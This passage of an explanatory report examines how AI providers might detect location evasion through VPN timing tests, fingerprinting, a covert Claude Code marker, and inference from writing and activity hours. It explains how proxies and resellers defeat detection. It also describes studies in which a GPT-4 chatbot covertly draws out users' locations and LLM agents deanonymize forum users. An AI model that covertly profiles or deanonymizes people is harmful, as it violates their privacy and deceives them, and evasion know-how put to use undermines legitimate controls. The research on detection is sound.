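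Schwartz and colleagues measured 130,000 connections in autumn 2024. Replies through a VPN typically took 109% longer than the neighbours' replies, while direct replies typically took 5% longer. SNITCH classified 89–93% of connections correctly in North America, Europe and Oceania, but was less accurate in Africa, South America and parts of Asia, where delays vary more. It started to work when the user was about 500 km from the VPN server, half the distance that Ramesh and colleagues considered necessary.

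SNITCH is riskier for ordinary users than its accuracy figures suggest. Over all regions, after discarding low-confidence results, Schwartz and colleagues reported 89.1% accuracy and 89.7% precision, and SNITCH caught 93.9% of VPN connections. Together, these figures imply that about 65% of the test connections used a VPN and that SNITCH wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the rest. The false alarms were partly deliberate, since Schwartz and colleagues considered a missed VPN worse than a false alarm. Another cause is that the Atlas devices are often on business networks, which are consistently faster than home connections, so a home user without a VPN can look too slow for their location.

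The study could test only 17,300 of its 42,000 direct addresses, which represented honest users, because the rest had no Atlas device close enough. Nearly all VPN servers did, because data centres tend to have one. Schwartz and colleagues also had no worldwide pool of volunteers to act as direct users, so they rented access to home devices through a residential proxy company and timed only the part of the connection that ended at the device.

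In *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025), Xue, Stanley and colleagues studied what the layer gap could reveal to a government censor who watches traffic between a user and a proxy abroad but sends no probes. The proxy acknowledges each packet quickly, but the reply takes longer because it has to come from the website behind the proxy.

Xue and colleagues visited 5,000 popular websites through proxies, with their detector set to flag at most 1% of ordinary traffic. It caught only about 20% of individual connections, because many websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world, often a few milliseconds from the proxy. But loading a page opens dozens of connections, and the detector caught at least one of them in over 70% of visits. To measure false positives, they ran it on 102 million connections from a US internet provider and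 counted every detection as an error. Email caused nearly a third of these errors despite making up less than 1% of the traffic, because mail programs don't follow the regular request-and-reply pattern that the detector assumes.

An AI provider can't run this test because it is at the far end of the connection, but the study suggests two ways to improve the tests it can run. The provider can combine many connections from one user, which catches far more than judging each one separately. It should also check its detector on real traffic, where ordinary email can be the main source of errors.

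### Proxies in people's homes

Residential proxies forward traffic through ordinary home connections or phones, so websites receive a real home IP address that is located where it appears to be. Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, in *Beyond RTT* (2026), studied the largest provider, Bright Data, which operates over 72 million such addresses in 195 countries. Some people install an app like Bright Data's EarnApp, which pays them to share their connection. Others download a free game or weather app whose developer earns money by including proxy code, and they often don't realise that strangers' traffic is passing through their phone.

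A Bright Data customer's request goes first to one of the company's gateway servers, then to a home device, and from there to the website. Because the website receives the traffic from the home device, blocklisting the gateways would not help it, and blocklisting the device would also block its owner. An internet provider can see the gateways but would struggle to keep a list of them up to date, because Bright Data switches most gateway connections about every ten minutes.

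Ali and colleagues ran EarnApp on an emulated Android phone and recorded its traffic from April 2024 to July 2025, collecting about 900 GB, including 110,000 connections that the phone relayed for Bright Data's customers. They asked what two observers could detect from the size and timing of packets, without reading their contents.

The home's internet provider can see traffic both to the gateway and to the websites. Connections to the gateway stay open for a long time and upload a lot of data, which is unusual for a home. One classifier recognised 98% of these connections while wrongly flagging 0.01% of others. A second classifier looked for traffic that matched the flow to the gateway, and found 99.6% of the individual connections the phone was relaying, with 99.6% precision.

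A website, like an AI provider, sees only the connections that reach it. For this case, Ali and colleagues trained a classifier on connections to 100 websites, using mainly the timing of the first 20 packets. In testing, it detected 98% of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. Precision was 98.8% when about one connection in seven was relayed. With the same error rates, it fell to 71% when there was one relayed connection for every 200 direct ones.

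Scripts generated all the direct traffic in the study by opening websites in Chrome, scrolling and clicking links at rates meant to resemble light, medium and heavy users. Ali and colleagues did this so that both kinds of traffic came from the same device and network, but real homes also produce traffic from video calls, consoles and televisions. In the website test, the relayed connections came from Bright Data's real customers, using their own software, while every direct connection came from the same scripts in the same place. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise the scripts, in which case it would do worse on real visitors.

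### Proxies that change their timing

The experiments so far assume that the proxy company isn't trying to hide the delay. Ali and colleagues tested the strongest classifier from earlier work on residential proxies against a proxy that deliberately altered its timing. The classifier relied on the same gap between layers that CalcuLatency measures. Its recall, the share of proxy connections it catches, fell from 99% to 8%.

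Their own method held up better from the internet provider's position. The classifier that matched relayed traffic to gateway traffic still caught 86% of relayed connections under the same timing changes, and 63% when the proxy changed both its timing and its packet sizes.

A website can't use that method, because it never sees the gateway traffic. Ali and colleagues did not test their website classifier against altered timing, though they expected this to weaken it in a similar way. They argued that a proxy company would have to slow down its own service to escape detection. This seems to conflict with their finding that the change that defeated the older classifier would have minimal impact on customers. Since the website classifier depends mostly on timing, its 98% recall probably applies only to proxies that don't try to hide.

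Ali and colleagues knew of no residential proxy company that used such methods, probably because few networks try to block residential proxies. If AI providers began to rely on timing tests, proxy companies would have more reason to adopt them.

### VPN servers that are somewhere else

A VPN's advertised location can also be false. Zachary Weinberg, a graduate researcher in Pittsburgh, was using VPNs to study censorship. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he connected through a server supposedly in Saudi Arabia and opened a gambling site, expecting the official notice that gambling is prohibited. The notice did not appear because the server was in Germany.

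Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, checked 2,269 servers from seven VPN companies, which together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. About 90% of the servers ignored pings, so the researchers sent signals through each server to machines in known places. The measured times therefore included the trip between their own computer in Frankfurt and the server. They estimated the time for that trip by having the computer ping itself through the VPN and halving the result. After subtracting it, they used the round-trip-time bound to draw a region that had to contain the server.

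The region lay entirely within the advertised country for 989 servers and entirely outside it for 638. For the other 642, it covered the advertised country and at least one more. These totals include 353 cases that the researchers settled with extra evidence, such as maps of data centres. Of the 638 servers outside their advertised country, 401 were on a different continent from it. Most of the servers were in countries with cheap and reliable hosting, such as the Czech Republic, Germany and the United States.

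Geolocation databases often repeated VPN companies' false claims about where their servers were. For one company, the measurements supported between 40% and 61% of its advertised locations, depending on how the researchers counted the uncertain ones, but five databases matched 91–99% of them. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that VPN companies influence the databases, though they had no hard evidence. Researchers writing in The Conversation reported that some services manipulate internet routing records to appear to be elsewhere, and found at least six that sent traffic through a different country from the one they claimed.

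More recent checks suggest that the problem persists. Dowling, Martins and Donnini examined over 150,000 addresses from 20 popular VPNs for *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* and found that 17 of the VPNs had traffic leaving from a different country than advertised. NordVPN's "Bahamas" server replied to a machine in Miami in 0.27 ms, so it was at most about 28 km away. Widely used databases had the wrong country for about 8,000 of the addresses. All three researchers work for IPinfo, which competes with those databases, but a reply that fast is hard to explain unless the server was near Miami.

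Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido, who have no such commercial interest, checked 221 addresses from four VPN companies in 14 countries for *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) and rejected 48 of them (22%). Half of the 48 failed because a database disagreed with the advertised country, and half because a device in the same city did not get a reply within a millisecond. A slow network can also cause an address to fail the second test, so the share with false locations may be lower than 22%.

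These errors can block legitimate customers. Ramesh and colleagues found that servers one VPN company advertised as being in Venezuela, Mexico and four other countries were much closer to the researchers' lab in Michigan. OpenAI doesn't support Venezuela. If its location database repeated the advertised location, someone in Ohio who chose the "Venezuela" server to watch a football match could find ChatGPT blocked, though neither she nor the server was in Venezuela. False locations also undermine SNITCH, which would look for neighbours in the Bahamas if a Miami server were listed there.

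### Testing the claimed location directly

A provider could test whether a user is where they claim to be without first determining whether they are using a VPN. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) describes a system for this called Client Presence Verification. It picks three trusted servers that form a triangle around the claimed location. Each sends a signed timestamp to the user's browser, which forwards it to the other two. If the timestamps take too long to travel through the browser, compared with the time messages take to travel directly between the servers, the user is probably outside the triangle.

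In trials with 80 research machines in North America and triangles of different sizes, the system wrongly accepted 1% of machines outside the triangle and wrongly rejected 2% of those inside, not counting machines near the edges. That took 600 rounds of measurement per machine. With ten rounds, which is closer to what an impatient user would tolerate, the error rates roughly doubled, to 2.1% and 4.1%.

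A machine inside the triangle could defeat the test by handling the timestamps for the user. Abdou and van Oorschot propose attaching a small computing puzzle to each timestamp, so that a relay solving puzzles for many users at once would fall behind and the delay would reveal it. This might work against a cheap public VPN with thousands of customers, but a relay serving a handful of people could easily keep up. The public demonstration of the system did not yet include the puzzles.

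### What VPN use says about a user

Even a perfect VPN detector would establish only that a connection uses a VPN. Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which most VPN users gave privacy and security as their reasons. Some people use a VPN for work, and others may have forgotten that a feature like iCloud Private Relay is on. DW's *Anything but safe* (2025) describes how a VPN may be the only way for people living under censorship to read independent news. Xue and colleagues give the example of Myanmar, which began blocking VPNs and proxies in May 2024 after citizens used them to get around the censorship that followed the military coup.

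Someone may leave a VPN on all day and open a chatbot through it without thinking about the chatbot's regional rules. A person hiding that they are in an unsupported region and a person hiding from their own government can use the same server, and their connections look the same.

Detecting a VPN also doesn't show why someone is using it. Ramesh and colleagues recommend treating a detected proxy as one sign among several, and they acknowledge that website owners could misuse their system to punish all VPN users. An AI provider that finds a VPN has grounds to look at the account's payment details or its other connections, but if it bans every such account, it will mostly ban people who have done nothing wrong.

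### Why resellers escape every network test

All the tests above check whether the connection continues past the machine the provider can see. With an ordinary VPN or proxy, the user's browser holds the encrypted session with the provider and the intermediary only passes it along, so a message to the browser takes longer than a ping to the intermediary. Xue and colleagues explicitly excluded intermediaries that end the encrypted session themselves, and an unauthorised reseller is normally one of these.

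A reseller might rent a server in Singapore and have a customer in Shanghai. The customer's software connects to the server and sends a question. That connection ends at the server, which opens a separate one to the provider and sends the question as a new request with the reseller's API key. The server then passes the answer back to Shanghai over the first connection.

The provider's measurements would be the same wherever the customer was, because they reach only the reseller's server in Singapore. That server replies to pings, completes the TCP exchange and holds the encrypted session, so there is no gap between the round-trip times at different layers. SNITCH would find that the server replies as fast as its neighbours, and a geolocation database would correctly place it in Singapore. An address list might show that it is in a data centre, but many legitimate API customers also connect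 from data centres. CalcuLatency needs to exchange messages with the customer's browser, and the provider is connected only to the reseller's software.

The travel company with a booking assistant also forwards other people's questions through its server. Proving that a server does this would therefore not tell a provider whether the server's operator is a forbidden reseller or a business using the API as intended. To tell them apart, the provider needs evidence beyond network data, such as who pays for the account and whether it belongs to a group of accounts under the same control.

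## Checking device, software and payment signals against the claimed location

A VPN changes the IP address a provider sees, but the laptop's clock stays on local time, the browser still requests pages in the user's own language, and the phone number and bank card on the account still belong to some country. A consistency test compares these signs with the country of the IP address and treats a mismatch as suspicious.

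### What a mismatch is worth

Most of these signals are easy to collect. A browser sends a list of preferred languages with every request, and a script on the web page can read the device's time zone. Phone numbers start with a country code, and the first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it.

A mismatch should raise suspicion only to the extent that it is more common among people hiding their location than among everyone else. A Russian-language browser is weak evidence that someone in Berlin is hiding their location, because many Russian speakers live there. A time zone that disagrees with the IP address is a stronger sign, because most devices set their clocks automatically, but anyone who uses a distant VPN server for privacy will show the same mismatch. The provider also has to check the name of the time zone in the device's settings, not just the hour, because Singapore,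 which OpenAI supports, keeps the same clock time as Shanghai and Hong Kong, which it doesn't.

Suppose the consultant from Lyon spends a week in Singapore and connects through her employer's VPN server in Frankfurt. Meanwhile, a man in Shanghai takes some care to make his account look Singaporean.

| Sign | Consultant, in Singapore | Evader, in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Germany | Singapore |
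| Time zone | Singapore | Singapore |
| Browser language | French | English |
| Phone number | France | Singapore |
| Card | France | Singapore |

The test flags her because her signals point to three countries, even though she would be a legitimate customer in any of them. It passes him, despite his being in an unsupported region, because his signals all point to one country. The test goes wrong partly because her mismatches all have the same cause, which is that she is a French person travelling with a work laptop. A classifier that added up points for each mismatch would count that one fact several times.

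These checks catch careless evaders. Someone in China who buys a VPN subscription and changes nothing else will have a Dutch IP address but a Chinese time zone, phone number and card. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes users who combine a VPN with a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method. That is generally enough for ChatGPT, but users on Chinese social media frequently report that Anthropic suspended them anyway. Either their precautions had gaps or Anthropic was relying on other signals. The reports can't show how often careful evaders succeed, since people whose accounts still work have little reason to post about it.

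### Recognising a device

A provider could clear the consultant if it knew that the same laptop had connected from Lyon every working day for a year. Cookies can show this, but users delete them. A device fingerprint is a set of technical traits that together can single out a browser or device, such as the screen size, graphics chip, installed fonts, number of processor cores and browser version. A script on the page reads these traits at each visit, so the fingerprint doesn't depend on anything the site has stored on the device.

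According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a good fingerprint is unique, meaning that two devices are unlikely to have the same one, and stable, meaning that it stays the same despite ordinary change and deliberate attempts to alter it.

Researchers measure uniqueness in bits. If a fraction *p* of devices share a trait, then seeing that trait gives

log₂(1/*p*) bits of information.

Each bit of identifying information halves the number of possible devices. A trait that half of all devices share gives one bit, a trait that one in eight has gives three, and picking out one device among a billion takes about 30. The bits from different traits add up only if the traits are independent. Suppose one device in 16 has its clock on Shanghai time, one in 16 has its browser in Chinese, and one in 20 has both. Each trait alone gives four bits, but the pair gives 4.3 rather than eight because the two traits mostly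 occur on the same devices.

*What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026) measured this on 1,095 participants. The browser and operating system together gave 2.96 bits on average, about as much as sorting people into eight equal groups. Adding version numbers raised this to 4.28 bits, and about 3% of participants then had a unique combination. A full conventional fingerprint gave 10.09 bits, with 1,091 different fingerprints in the study.

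No fingerprint in the study could have scored above log₂(1,095), or 10.10 bits, so the study can't show whether those fingerprints would still be unique among the hundreds of millions of people who use a popular chatbot. Older studies have the same problem. In Panopticlick, an early large-scale experiment described in *Beyond the Crawl* (2025), 83.6% of browsing sessions had a unique fingerprint. But *SoK* (2025), a review of web tracking, notes that findings on uniqueness vary with dataset size, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to other populations or to real browsing.

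Stability is the weaker property. According to *SoK*, 80% of browser fingerprints change within ten days. Many of those changes are small, such as a new version number after an update, so a provider that tolerates small differences can often still match the device. But this tolerance also makes it easier to confuse two people with the same model of laptop.

Making a device signature more distinctive can make it less stable. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* also tested a signature based on WebGPU, a feature that lets a website run calculations on the visitor's graphics chip. The signature included how long the calculations took. Combined with only the browser and operating system, it distinguished all 1,095 participants, but it often failed to match exactly when the same people came back. Some of its distinctiveness was probably noise, since timings vary from one run to the next.

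A provider can use a device fingerprint to recognize a device it has seen before, which helps the consultant. It can also use fingerprints to link accounts that share a device and to detect a device whose traits don't fit together. A fingerprint alone doesn't show which country the device is in.

### Fingerprinting AI agents

Users can try to disguise these traits, and some have innocent reasons to, since several browsers alter or hide them to prevent tracking. A study of AI web agents shows how easily a disguise can backfire. Web agents are programs in which a language model operates a browser for its user, clicking links and filling in forms. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built websites for such programs to visit and recorded each visit at three layers:

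- the IP address and the network it belongs to;
- the opening message of the encrypted connection, which lists the encryption methods that the visiting software supports, in an order typical of that software;
- the browser fingerprint.

Six web agents, ordinary automation tools, and members of the team using Chrome and Firefox visited the sites. The team then trained a classifier to identify the tool or human behind each visit. The results below are averages over ten runs, each testing the classifier on a fifth of about 1,370 visits.

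| Evidence used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Opening message only | 45.4% |
| IP address only | 59.6% |
| IP address and opening message | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint only | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

Agents that ran in their maker's data centre were the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 and 13 processor cores, a combination no other visitor had. Agents on the user's own computer inherited its address, its browser and much of its appearance, but some were still recognisable. In the tests of *FP-Agent* (2026), three local agents, including Claude, shared browser fingerprints, but two others, Comet and Skyvern, each had a distinctive one. Skyvern appeared to override parts of its own fingerprint.

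Several agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to make them look human, but in tests by Fayolle and colleagues, it often made them look less human. One agent, Crawl4AI, reported an old browser version in its requests, but a script on the page could still read the real one. In stealth mode it also gave a value for its notification setting that no genuine browser uses. Google's automatic bot check let through the ordinary versions of Crawl4AI and another agent, BrowserUse, but blocked their stealth versions. The consistency test applies to software too, since a single contradiction can expose a disguise.

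The 99.3% would almost certainly be lower on a real website. All the human visits came from two Linux laptops that also ran the local agents, and visits from the same machines appeared in both the training and the test data. The classifier only had to separate a few known configurations, whereas real visitors have millions. Agents could also be recognised without being stopped. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which both ran locally and used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every defence on the test sites.

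For an AI provider, the result for the IP address and opening message matters most on the API, because a customer's server runs no web page and so has no browser fingerprint. The opening message passes through a VPN unchanged, but when a request comes through a reseller, the message describes the software on the reseller's server. Anthropic therefore tried a signal that the reseller would pass on to it without noticing.

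### The marker in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer, where it can read files and execute commands. It sends its requests to Anthropic's API by default, but a setting lets the user send them to another server. Companies use this setting to route requests through internal gateways that log or meter them, and resellers have their customers use it to reach the reseller's server.

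Claude Code began checking that setting in version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April 2026. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, nothing happened. Otherwise Claude Code compared the server's name with a built-in list of 147 internet domains, searched the name for 11 keywords such as "deepseek" and "moonshot", and checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two zones of mainland China. The list included domains of Chinese companies and of services that resell Claude, as well as all of China's national domain, .cn.

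The software then hid the results in a sentence that it sends to the model with other background information, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." It replaced the apostrophe with one of three near-identical characters, depending on whether the match was in the list, the keywords or both. If the time zone was Chinese, it also changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. The original apostrophe and its three substitutes, combined with the two date formats, make eight combinations, or three bits. Hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary is called steganography.

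A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the check at the end of June, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. The developer Thereallo (2026) published and explained the code from version 2.1.196 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. The lists in the code were lightly scrambled, so a simple text search would not have found them. The background information that carried the marker could also include the user's email address in plain text.

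Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, compared several releases and confirmed that version 2.1.90 had no such check. He found that the check read only the server's name and the time zone. It didn't look up the IP address or search the computer for a VPN, so it didn't mark someone in Shanghai who used a VPN and Anthropic's normal address.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on X that the check was "an experiment we launched in March" against unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and would do so in the next day's release. The code was already two months old when the US order of 12 June was issued, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggested that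 the order might have prompted it. The release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check, and those for the 1 July release, Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, did not mention its removal.

Alibaba responded by classing Claude Code as high-risk software and barring its staff from using it at work from 10 July, according to Shen's *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026), published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. On 8 July, a vulnerability database linked to China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). The database told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade.

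"Backdoor" is too strong for the code that Thereallo and Schmalbach examined. A backdoor normally gives an outsider control of a machine or access to what is on it, but this code passed on three facts about its settings. Schmalbach called it "covert route fingerprinting". Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, reported the company's response that users in China weren't supposed to have the product. According to ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), the consensus on the Reddit forum for Claude users was that the check was a "reasonable, if sneaky" way to fight abuse.

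### What the marker could establish

The marker had one advantage over the network tests, which reach no further than a reseller's server. It was in the text of the request, which the reseller has to pass on for the model to answer. An intermediary that forwarded everything would therefore deliver the marker to Anthropic. Schmalbach captured no live traffic, so he couldn't say how many intermediaries did.

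A request with a mark for a known reseller's domain would be good evidence that the account belonged to a reseller. A keyword mark for a Chinese laboratory may have been even more telling. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies let developers use Claude Code with the companies' own models by sending its requests to the companies' servers, so those requests normally never reach Anthropic. If one did reach Anthropic with the keyword mark, a server with the laboratory's name in its address had probably forwarded it to Claude, which is what someone collecting answers for distillation would do.

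The time zone proved much less. It showed how the computer's clock was set, which usually but not always matches where the computer is. It didn't show the user's nationality or who controlled the account. If a French car maker's engineers in Wuhan used the company's own gateway at a .cn address, they would have carried both marks, just like a Chinese reseller's customers. Anthropic doesn't permit use from Wuhan, so it could have blocked those engineers under its location rule, but it would have been wrong to conclude that a Chinese company controlled their account. If one of them went home to Lyon and left the clock unchanged, even the inferred location would be wrong.

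Anthropic has not reported how many requests carried a mark, how many accounts it closed as a result or how many of those closures were mistakes. The only evidence that the experiment worked is that Anthropic ran it for three months, and Shihipar's remark about stronger protections suggests that better tools were available.

### Why the marker lost its value

Thereallo pointed out that a determined adversary could easily defeat the check, because its inputs were all settings the user controlled. An intermediary could also rewrite the sentence about the date. Nobody had a reason to do either until the check became known. Within days, publication gave resellers and laboratories a reason to adapt, but not ordinary companies with gateways.

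Suppose that before publication 1,000 accounts carried a mark and 800 of them belonged to resellers, a precision of 80%. If 95% of the resellers then removed the mark, 40 would remain alongside the 200 legitimate accounts, and precision would fall to 17%. Acting on the mark would then mostly punish legitimate users. Thereallo thought the check had this fault from the start, because it caught developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups more easily than serious adversaries.

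Thereallo and Schmalbach argued that Anthropic should have documented the check, for instance by sending the information in a labelled field. That would clearly have been better for honest users, especially in a program that can read a whole disk. But a reseller can delete a labelled field even more easily than it can correct an apostrophe, so a documented check would have caught only careless resellers. Anthropic had to choose between a secret check that would seriously damage trust when someone found it and an open one that its main targets could remove.

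### Reading the location from the device

Licensed online casinos in the United States check location openly, and the checks still work. IP addresses are too imprecise at New Jersey's border, so casinos there use location data from the player's device. On a phone, the casino's app requests the position that the operating system calculates from satellites, mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks. On a laptop, the player usually has to install a program that lists the Wi-Fi networks in range, and the casino's supplier looks them up on a map of known networks. GeoComply, a Canadian company, supplies these checks to most of the licensed US market.

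In a city, this typically places a device to within tens of metres. That is accurate enough to tell one bank of the Hudson from the other, though sites can still refuse players close to a border. When New Jersey's sites opened in 2013, they also turned away some players who were well inside the state.

The device still reports its own position, and a modified phone can report a false one. So the software also looks for VPNs, programs that fake a location, and remote-control tools that would let someone in Manhattan operate a laptop in Jersey City. It repeats the check during play, more often near the border. Someone trying to cheat has to defeat all of this at once, so it matters much less that everybody knows about the software.

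Online casino players accept software that inspects their computers because the state requires every licensed casino to check their location, which leaves them no legal alternative. An AI provider that demanded the same would lose customers to competitors that didn't, unless a government imposed the requirement on all providers. It would also collect precise locations from people who only wanted help with an email, when it needs to know only their country to apply its rule.

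The method would suit a chatbot's phone app best, since the phone can already supply its position if the user agrees. It can't work for most API customers, whose requests come from servers in data centres rather than from a user's phone or laptop. It wouldn't work for a reseller's customers for the same reason.

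## Inferring location and personal traits from writing and working hours

A request that comes through a reseller still contains the customer's words and arrives at a particular time, even though it has no browser fingerprint or phone location. A provider can use the words to guess where the writer is from, and the times of their requests to guess when they sleep.

### What writing gives away

The language of a message is the most obvious clue to where its writer is from, and small details can narrow it down. Someone who writes "colour" probably didn't learn to spell in the United States. "Lakh", meaning 100,000, points to South Asia. People also carry habits from their first language into their second. Russian has no articles, so Russian speakers often leave out "a" and "the" in English. A German or French speaker may write "I am living here since five years", because both languages use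 the present tense in that sentence.

Such habits show where someone learned to write, which may be far from where they live now. Mentions of local weather, shops or roads are better evidence of their current location. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, recognised the manoeuvre as typical of Melbourne.

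Staab and colleagues tested how well nine language models could infer personal traits from the comments of 520 Reddit users, taken from forums where people tend to reveal personal details. The researchers read the comments and recorded up to eight traits for each user, using search engines for the hard cases. They then scored the models on the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% correct.

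| Trait | Users with a usable label | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The 86% for location covers only the 232 users whom the researchers could place, so GPT-4 got a confirmed location for 200 of the 520 users, or 38%. Nobody asked the Reddit users where they lived, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. However, the models had to name a specific place, which is harder than identifying the country, and a provider usually needs only the country.

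After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes locations, organisations, dates and numbers, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, because slang and context remained.

They also simulated a chatbot that tries to find out where its user lives while appearing to make friendly conversation. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, with instructions not to reveal personal details when playing the users. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented people, the chatbot guessed the location correctly 60% of the time. This setup is closer to an AI provider's position than reading Reddit posts is, but a model playing both sides may include the clues it is good at spotting.

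### Matching a writer to a known person

Later systems are not clearly better at guessing single traits. AutoProfiler, a 2025 system in which four AI agents work together, scored 85–92%, but on a different test. Later systems have improved more at identifying the writer.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues started with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), misidentified 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

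To measure the effect of the number of candidates, Lermen and colleagues then built a system that searches a fixed pool. A language model summarises each person's writing, a similarity search shortlists the closest profiles, and stronger models pick one and give a confidence rating. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system found the right account for 54% of people when set to be right in 90% of its answers, and for 45% when set to 99%. An older method that compares lists of attributes found 0.1%. With a cheaper setting of the system, the share fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

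The amount of personal detail mattered much more. In a test on 9,781 Reddit users, the system had to match each person's posts in one film forum with their posts in others, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A provider might use such a system to recognise a banned customer who returns under a new name. Nearly all new customers would be people it has never banned, so the system would have to stay silent almost every time. Lermen and colleagues express this as

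precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πF* + (1 − *π*)*N*),

where *π* is the share of people who have a true match in the pool, *T* and *F* are the shares of those people whom the system matches rightly and wrongly, and *N* is the share of people without a match to whom it assigns one anyway. They estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, the system could find 9% of them at 90% precision.

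That estimate requires *N* to be at most about one in a million. The test included only 5,000 people without a match, so a single error would have meant a rate of one in 5,000. The system must therefore have made no errors at that setting, but it could also have made none in 5,000 attempts if the true rate were 0.06%. In that case, precision would be about 1.5%, and nearly all the supposed returning customers would be strangers.

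The Hacker News users had also published their identities, so they were probably less careful than someone evading a ban. Traditional authorship tests measure style, such as the frequency of small words like "of" and "but". Lermen and colleagues rely mostly on what people talk about, so their method would work best on someone who chats about their job and hobbies, and worst on a customer who sends only code.

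### Reading a time zone from hours of activity

People mostly sleep at night, so the hours when someone sends no requests suggest a time zone. In *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026), Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory measured how well this works on forums devoted to particular places. They dropped forums that were too vague or spanned several time zones, leaving 1,134 with a known zone.

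Their best method counts a forum's comments in each hour of the day by UTC, the world's reference clock. It divides each count by the total, which gives 24 shares that add up to 1, and compares this profile *P* with the profile *Q* of each forum in a reference set. The measure of difference is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*h*) log(*P*(*h*) / *Q*(*h*)), summed over the 24 hours *h*.

The measure is zero if the two profiles are identical and grows as they diverge. The method assigns the forum the time zone of the closest reference profile. It was exactly right for 74% of forums, and its average error was about 29 minutes. A few thousand comments, or less than a month of activity, were enough to get close to that accuracy.

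A simpler method needs no references. It assumes that activity is lowest at 4 a.m. local time, so if the quietest hour is *h* in UTC, then

time zone = ((4 − *h* + 12) mod 24) − 12.

For a forum that is quietest at 20:00 UTC, the method estimates a time zone of (−4 mod 24) − 12 = 8, or eight hours ahead of UTC. It was exactly right only 22% of the time, but its average error was about an hour, compared with 4.6 hours for weighted random guessing.

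The largest errors came from forums whose members lived somewhere else. People outside North Korea write the posts on r/pyongyang, so its daily posting pattern was nearly the reverse of Pyongyang's, and tourists distorted the pattern on r/vatican. In a few cases the method correctly located a forum that had been mislabeled. For example, mapping software had put the Alsace forum in Alsace, California.

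Della Negra and colleagues make no claim about individuals, whose schedules vary far more than a crowd's. *Time-Zone Geolocation of Crowds in the Dark Web* (La Morgia and colleagues, 2018) also estimated time zones only for groups, in this case visitors to forums on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their network address. Della Negra and colleagues describe its evaluation as limited and qualitative, covering four forums.

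This makes the method a poor test of a single account, but it may be useful on resellers' traffic. When thousands of customers share a reseller's API key, the reseller's server passes on their requests roughly as they arrive, so the key's traffic shows the daily pattern of the whole group. If a key's traffic comes from a server in Frankfurt but falls quiet at 20:00 UTC every day, its users are probably in East Asia, which none of the network tests could reveal. The key might still belong to a legitimate German company with an app that is popular in Singapore.

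### One time zone, many countries

Even a perfect estimate of a user's time zone would often not be enough to identify the user's country. Della Negra and colleagues point out that UTC+1 covers Denmark, Italy, Algeria and Cameroon. For OpenAI, the difficult cases are zones that contain both supported and unsupported places. China and Hong Kong share a clock time with Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia. North Korea shares its time with Japan and South Korea, and Havana with Miami.

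Seasonal clock changes can separate some neighbours. Vilnius and Minsk are too close together for the VPN timing tests, but Lithuania changes its clocks twice a year and Belarus doesn't, so the two cities are an hour apart in winter and on the same time in summer. An account whose whole routine moves by an hour against UTC in late March and back in October fits Vilnius better. But a provider would need months of data to see such a small shift in one person's habits, and the method can't separate Singapore from China because neither changes its clocks.

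### Shift workers, scheduled jobs and AI agents

Someone who sleeps during the day has a misleading activity profile. Suppose a nurse in Lyon works nights and is least active at noon. In winter that is 11:00 UTC, so the 4 a.m. rule gives UTC−7, Denver's time zone. Weekend shifts, jet lag and small children cause smaller errors.

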